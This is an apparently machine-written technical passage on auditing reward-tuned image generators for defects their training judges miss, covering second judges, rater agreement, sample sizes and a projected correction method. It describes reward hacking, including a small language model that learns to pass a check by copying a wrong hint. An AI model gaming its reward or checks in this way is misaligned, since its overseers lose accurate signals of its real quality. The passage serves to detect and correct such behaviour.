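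Moya and colleagues also tested a different penalty, which discourages weights at which the reward is very sensitive to small changes. They applied it to their toy problem with fixed responses, assessed each run under two opposite rulebooks, and found no setting that satisfied both. Without the penalty, training was selective at every recorded moment under one rulebook and never under the other. With the strongest penalty, it was never selective under the first and was selective less than a quarter of the time under the second.

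### What a second judge can add

A second judge with different abilities provides new information. If a text reader rejects BAKRY, that is evidence against the lenient rulebook. *GRPO-Guard* used other models as a check in this way. While tuning generators on object layout or lettering, it tracked scores from the preference model PickScore and measured image quality with a combination of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. If the training reward keeps rising while one of these scores falls, something is probably going wrong.

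The check covers only errors that the second judge penalizes. In the labeled pairs that Hong and colleagues collected, HPSv2 did no better than chance at scoring the artifact-free image higher, and UnifiedReward gave both images the same score in almost half of the pairs. A combination that includes these models may detect a general loss of quality, but it is unreliable at detecting defects such as a sixth finger.

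Tuning can also make a second judge less useful than it looked before tuning. In the earlier case, 20% of images have misspelled signs, and the training judge always detects the same 30% of them, those on large signs. Suppose a second judge detects half of all misspellings: all of those on large signs and two in seven of those on small ones. Before tuning, it flags 10% of images. If tuning eliminates the misspellings on large signs, the true defect rate falls only to 14.9%, but the second judge now flags 4.3% of images. The developer would think that tuning had removed more than half of the misspellings, when it had removed about a quarter.

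Before relying on a second judge, a developer should test it on the defects that the training judge misses, because two general-purpose models may well miss the same ones. Parthasarathy and colleagues compared models' ratings of image pairs with people's, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored about 0.15 on anatomy, and they scored 0.12 and 0.10 respectively on artifacts. The other three models tested did worse on both. These models date from 2024, and some newer ones detect defects far better, but a newer training judge and second judge can still share weaknesses.

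Planting known errors is a practical way to test a filter. *WeLM-Image* used this method to choose a filter for training examples that combine several reference images, deliberately corrupting some of them. A vision-language model caught nearly all of the failures and rejected few valid examples, while cutoffs on automatic scores, such as facial similarity and aesthetic quality, rejected many valid ones. Developers can only plant errors they already know about, so this kind of test can't replace people who look for unexpected ones.

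### Designing an audit

An audit is a planned human inspection of a sample of outputs. It is used here to estimate how often a defect occurs in images from the base model and from the tuned one, so the two sets must differ only in the model that made them.

The developer first fixes a list of prompts that the training didn't use, with enough hands, written words and countable objects to give defects a chance to appear. For each prompt, both models generate an image from the same fixed random seed. They should use the settings that users will get, because Flow-GRPO's rougher 10-step training images would give misleading defect rates.

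Raters then view the images one at a time, in random order. They aren't told which model made each image, because people who expect tuning to help may inspect the tuned images less carefully. If tuning has changed the style, raters may still learn to recognize tuned images by their cartoon look or saturated colors. Raters should also view each image at full size, because a missing stroke in a letter or a fused fingertip can be impossible to see in a thumbnail.

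Raters work through a checklist for each image. Hu and colleagues provide a good model in *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*. Participants could report defects of the whole image, such as large areas of abnormal text or a violation of common sense, or click on a spot and choose a reason. For hands, the reasons included abnormal structure, the wrong number of fingers, abnormal posture and abnormal nails. Participants could also type in defects that weren't on the list. Without that option, raters can report only the defects that the developer already suspects.

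Auditors should also record on the checklist whether each image shows a hand, a word or a countable group. They should then report how often each defect appears among images where it could occur, alongside its rate across all images.

Hu and colleagues took several steps to make the ratings consistent. They used a pilot with 15 people and 40 images to improve the instructions, the list of reasons and the interface. Participants in the main study practiced on 11 images and could compare their answers with the researchers'. They then rated the 600 images in four batches with breaks, and saw 12 images twice so the researchers could check whether their answers changed. The study took each person about 10 hours, or roughly a minute per image.

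The researchers removed participants who worked too fast, contradicted themselves on the repeated images or disagreed too much with the majority. The last criterion is risky in an audit because it could exclude the only rater who notices a subtle defect, and that rater may be the most valuable.

At least two people should rate every image independently. Suppose that, among 300 images, the first rater reports malformed hands in 60 and the second in 54, and that they agree on 45 of these. They give the same answer for 276 images, or 92%. But two raters who flagged images at random at these rates would already agree on 69.2%, so the audit should report kappa, which corrects for chance:

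$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.692}{1 - 0.692} \approx 0.74$$

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many defects both raters missed. The second rater found 45 of the first rater's 60 defects, or 75%. If the second rater, who reported 54 defects, also found 75% of all defects, the total is 54/0.75 = 72. Between them, the two raters flagged 69 images, so they missed about three. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate assumes that every report is correct and that the raters miss defects independently. If some defects are hard for everyone to notice, the true total is higher.

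### Why preference is the wrong question

Raters could instead see the base and tuned images side by side and pick the one they prefer. This would be quicker, and their preferences would be useful for choosing a model, but they would provide little information about any one defect.

The win rate can barely change even when defects become much more common, as the preference-model formula described earlier shows. Suppose tuning adds warm light, which raises an image's score with people by 1 point, while a malformed hand lowers it by half a point. An image in warm light with a malformed hand then still beats one in flat light with a sound hand 62% of the time. If 20% of images have malformed hands both before and after tuning, people choose the tuned image 73% of the time. If tuning nearly doubles the defect rate, to 36%, they still choose the tuned image 71% of the time.

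Real preferences may work in a similar way. Parthasarathy and colleagues had more than 40 people rate pairs of images on six qualities and give an overall rating. The overall rating correlated strongly with aesthetics, style, composition, anatomy and freedom from artifacts, but not with whether the picture had the right objects. The researchers suggest that people may care relatively little about this when they choose between images. Alternatively, the two images in a pair may seldom have differed in their objects. Either way, a developer who asks only for an overall preference could easily overlook an increase in missing or extra objects.

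### How many images to inspect

A small audit can rule out a common defect but not a rare one. If a defect occurs in a share $p$ of images, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so an audit that finds no defects in 300 images shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. For a sample of $n$ images, this limit is approximately $3/n$. If only 150 of the images show hands, the limit for malformed hands is about 2% of images with hands.

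These figures assume that the images are independent, but images generated from the same prompt may not be. At the extreme, a generator that has lost its variety produces nearly the same picture for a prompt from every seed. Thirty images for each of ten prompts then amount to ten observations, and finding no defects shows only that the rate is below about 26%. It is safer to use many prompts with one image each, plus a smaller set of prompts with many seeds each to measure the loss of variety.

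Comparing two models takes more images. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be their defect rates. The number of images needed from each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At one minute per image, the work for a single rater comes to:

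| Change in defect rate | Images per model | Hours for both sets |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 36% | 120 | 4 |
| 20% to 26% | 770 | 26 |
| 20% to 22% | 6,500 | 217 |

The first row matches the earlier example in which tuning made hands visible much more often, a change that a morning of auditing would reveal. Most audits can't detect a rise of two percentage points, so a developer who needs to detect one has to use an automatic detector that people have checked.

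Rater mistakes increase the number of images an audit needs. Suppose raters notice 80% of defects and report a defect in 5% of images that have none. A true rise in the defect rate from 20% to 36% then looks like a rise from 20% to 32%, and detecting it takes about 205 images per model instead of 120.

Using the same seeds for both models can reduce the number of images needed, because the same starting noise may lead to the same defect in both. Suppose the defect rate rises from 20% to 26%, and 14% of the prompt-and-seed pairs give a defective image from both models. Tuning has then introduced the defect in 12% of pairs and removed it in 6%. Comparing these two shares takes about 385 pairs, which is half as many images as independent samples would need. The reduction disappears if tuning has changed the pictures so much that a seed no longer has a similar effect in both models. The developer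 also has to analyze the images as pairs, since the formula above treats them as unrelated.

### When to repeat the audit

A single audit at the end of training can't show when a defect began to spread, and some defects come and go. In the long Flow-GRPO run by McAllister and colleagues, strong horizontal stripes at round 830 were gone by round 835. An audit at round 835 would have missed them, and a developer who released the model from round 830 would have shipped them. So any version intended for release needs its own audit.

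Saving a model frequently during training costs much less than auditing it frequently. Suppose a developer saves a copy every 10 rounds and audits every 200. If the defect rate has risen between rounds 200 and 400, the developer can audit the copy from round 300, then the one from round 250 if the rate had already risen by round 300, or round 350 if it had not, and keep halving the interval this way. About five audits are enough to find the start of a steady increase, but they may miss the start of an intermittent defect like the stripes.

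Across different training methods, it makes more sense to audit each time the reward rises by a set amount than after a fixed number of rounds. The paired method of McAllister and colleagues reached about the same reward after 70 rounds as Flow-GRPO did after 830. An audit every 200 rounds would have been too late for the paired method and more frequent than necessary for Flow-GRPO. A reward-based schedule also needs an upper limit on the number of rounds between audits, to catch drift while the reward stays constant.

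Frequent audits also produce more false alarms. If each of ten independent audits has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%. Lowering the chance to 0.5% per audit keeps the total near 5%, but detecting a rise in a defect's rate from 20% to 36% then takes about 200 images per model. The same problem arises within an audit that tests many defects. A developer can treat an unexpected result as provisional until new images confirm it.

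### How developers use human evaluation

Much of the human evaluation of tuned generators relies on comparisons, as on the Arena leaderboard. For *GRPO-Guard*, evaluators compared 100 pairs and recorded a win, a tie or a loss for image quality, match to the prompt and overall quality. Such a test can reveal the severe damage the paper describes. But with 100 pairs, the margin of error on a win rate near 70% is about 9 percentage points, so the test could not have detected the two-point drop in the example above. The clearest exception to the reliance on comparisons is the work of Li, Shi and colleagues on anatomy, in which eleven people counted errors before and after tuning.

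Some developers also check their models repeatedly. The *WeLM-Image* team runs evaluations throughout training to find lost abilities and gaps in the data, then adjusts the filters and the mix of training examples. The team's description doesn't specify whether people or models do the evaluating. Black and colleagues did an informal audit when they chose the last good version of each generator by eye, without counting defects. It is unclear how many developers regularly have people count defects, since a technical report may not mention every internal check.

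People can also take part in the training itself. In an experiment by McAllister and colleagues, a member of the team replaced the judge for four hours, comparing images in 50 rounds of 64 pairs each. The experiment used no reward model or existing preference data. The researchers say Flow-GRPO would have needed far more than four hours of feedback. Their paired method can learn from so few answers because a single choice between two images gives a direction for the update.

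Sample pictures of a baby bird and of a cat in a space station suggest that the method works but don't show whether defects became rarer. The person who compared the images spent four hours on 3,200 pairs, an average of 4.5 seconds per pair, compared with a minute per image in the study by Hu and colleagues. That is enough time to choose the more attractive picture, but hardly enough to count fingers in both. Having the person pick the image with fewer defects would give a more relevant signal but take longer. Someone else should do the audit, because the person who supplies the training signal is acting as the judge.

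### What human raters overlook

People miss defects too. In the data set by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, a second group of annotators reported artifacts in images that the first group had passed. Some of these reports may be false alarms, but probably not all of them. In the study by Parthasarathy and colleagues, the human evaluator was wrong more than a fifth of the time even on computer-rendered bodies with nothing else in the picture to distract from the joints.

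Raters also differ in what they count as a defect. All of Parthasarathy and colleagues' raters were AI researchers, so the team compared a subset of their ratings with those of college students. Kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.70, depending on the quality rated. The main raters agreed less on artifacts and style than on the other qualities, which the team attributes to the many "not relevant" answers.

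The way researchers combine ratings can also hide defects. Hu and colleagues classified an image as free of defects if most participants reported none, so a defect that 9 of the 23 participants noticed would not count. That may be reasonable for ordinary purposes, but in a search for defects that a judge has missed, it is better to have someone review every report and decide whether the defect is real.

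Because raters miss some defects, an audit underestimates the defect rate unless false alarms make up the difference. A comparison between two models can still be sound if raters miss the same share of defects in both. But background detail makes defects harder to spot, so a tuned generator that draws busier pictures could appear to have improved even if its defect rate has not fallen.

### Training on audit results

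Audit labels can also correct training directly. Moya and colleagues propose projected audit correction, a method that makes accepted errors less likely without slowing the growth of the pass rate.

Let $g$ be the direction in weight space that raises the pass rate fastest, and $h$ the direction that makes accepted errors more likely. Ordinary training moves along $g$. Simply subtracting $h$ would oppose the errors, but errors and correct outputs share the same weights and often have features in common, such as legible letters, so this could make correct outputs rarer too. The method therefore removes the part of $h$ that lies along $g$ and subtracts only the rest:

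$$v = h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g, \qquad \text{update direction} = g - \lambda v$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Because $v$ is orthogonal to $g$, subtracting $v$ does not change how fast the pass rate is growing at that moment. Every passing output is either correct or an accepted error, so any decrease in the growth of accepted errors is matched by an equal increase in the growth of correct outputs.

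Suppose there are only two weights, with $g = (2, 0)$ and $h = (1, 0.5)$. Correct outputs become more likely in the direction $g - h = (1, -0.5)$. Subtracting all of $h$ lowers the rate of errors by 1.25, but it also lowers the rate of correct outputs by 0.75. Subtracting the projected direction $v = (0, 0.5)$ instead lowers the rate of errors by 0.25 and raises the rate of correct outputs by 0.25. Ordinary training by itself raises both at a rate of 2, so the errors shrink only if $\lambda$ is greater than 8.

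Theorem 5.1 gives a longer-term guarantee. If $q$ is the share of passing outputs that are errors, then

$$q(t) \le q_\infty + \big(q(0) - q_\infty\big)\,e^{-\lambda\kappa t}, \qquad q_\infty = \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}$$

$D$ is an upper limit on how strongly ordinary training favors errors over correct outputs, and $\kappa$ measures how much effect the correction can have at a given strength. The upper limit on $q$ starts at the initial share and moves toward $q_\infty$ over time. With $D = 0.4$ and $\lambda\kappa = 1$, errors are therefore guaranteed to eventually make up no more than about 10% of passing outputs.

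The theorem requires that the audits cover every accepted error the model produces, that their labels are correct, and that the correction stays strong enough throughout. It also assumes exact gradients. If all of $h$ lies along $g$, nothing is left to subtract, so the method can't help.

Auditing every passing output is unrealistic, but random selection can replace it. If the developer audits each passing output with probability $\rho$ and gives every error found a weight of $1/\rho$, the estimate of $h$ is right on average. When one output in four is audited, for example, each error counts four times. Every passing output must have some chance of selection, so an audit limited to portraits provides no guarantee for signs in street scenes. Low probabilities also make the estimate noisy, because a few errors carry large weights.

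Moya and colleagues tested the method on the digit-replacement task described earlier, in which a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, could pass by copying a mostly wrong hint. At the start, 69.5% of its answers to test prompts passed and 30.5% were correct. Each run had 20 rounds and produced 320 answers. The table shows averages over five runs, including a version that subtracts all of $h$:

| Training | Passing answers audited | Passed (%) | Correct (%) |
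|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | None | 99.4 | 2.2 |
| Projected correction | All | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| Projected correction | Half | 99.1 | 93.9 |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 99.5 | 95.2 |
| Correction without projection | All | 99.7 | 98.4 |
| Correction without projection | Half | 99.1 | 97.2 |
| Correction without projection | A quarter | 99.5 | 96.1 |

Ordinary and corrected training runs ended with almost the same pass rate, so the judge's scores would not have shown that one model was nearly always wrong and the other nearly always right. With a quarter of passing answers audited, the projected correction used an average of only 72 labels per run.

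The model recovered because of the information in the labels, and the projection made little difference to the final result. The projection did help early on. With full auditing, 85.0% of answers were correct after five rounds with it, compared with 65.6% without it. By the end, the version without it did slightly better at every level of auditing, though mostly by less than the variation between runs.

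This test was favorable because the outputs were short texts, a program could determine exactly which were correct, and the correction in each round was at least as large as the ordinary update. Image audits have noisier labels, and image training runs are far larger. Auditing a quarter of the roughly 860,000 images in a full run by McAllister and colleagues would take one person about 3,600 hours at a minute per image. Auditing one image in a thousand would take about 14 hours, but each error found would then have a weight of 1,000. Nobody has shown that the method works for image generators under these conditions.

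### Simpler uses of an audit

Most developers will find it easier to use the audit to change the judge. They can use its labels to train or test a detector for the defect, then add the detector's score for each training image to the reward. ArtifactReward, built from about 200 labeled images, is one example. The *WeLM-Image* team trained a detector of malformed structures because general vision-language models were weak at recognizing them directly. The team found, however, that such a model could locate and explain a defect when given its rough category. Adding these explanations to the training data meant the detector needed only a modest number of human labels.

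A detector trained on a small audit can check every image generated during training, which people could never do. But it has its own blind spots, and training the generator against it won't penalize the defects it misses. The developer should keep some of the audited images out of the detector's training data to measure how often it is wrong, and have people audit the generator again after tuning with the detector.

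If the judge can already recognize the defect but its instructions don't mention it, revising the rubric is the easier fix. Adding a question such as "Does each visible hand have five fingers?" takes almost no effort, and the developer can test the new rubric before further training by rescoring the audited images. If malformed hands still score as high as sound ones, the judge isn't recognizing the defect, and only a different judge or a detector will help. *WeLM-Image* also describes a way to direct more training toward known weaknesses. The team tags every criterion by type and tracks each type's pass rate separately, so improvement on common criteria can't hide failure on rare ones, then draws more prompts from the types that fail.

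Stopping early requires no new judge. It suits a defect that began to spread late in training, and the developer can return to the last saved copy with an acceptable audit. But stopping doesn't repair a defect already present in the base model, and it gives up the improvements later training would have brought. *GRPO-Guard* warns that early stopping may leave a generator under-trained.

Restoring an earlier copy of the model and continuing with the same judge and settings is likely to produce the same defects, so the developer needs to change something first. Restoring can help if the developer also switches to a better judge, because the earlier copy may still produce defect-free kinds of picture that the later model has lost, and the new judge can reward them.

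Whichever change the developer makes, the next audit should include new prompts alongside the fixed ones. The fixed prompts make the results comparable over time. But after several rounds of changes to the rubric, the detector and the training data in response to the same 300 pictures, a low defect rate on the fixed prompts may no longer hold for other prompts.
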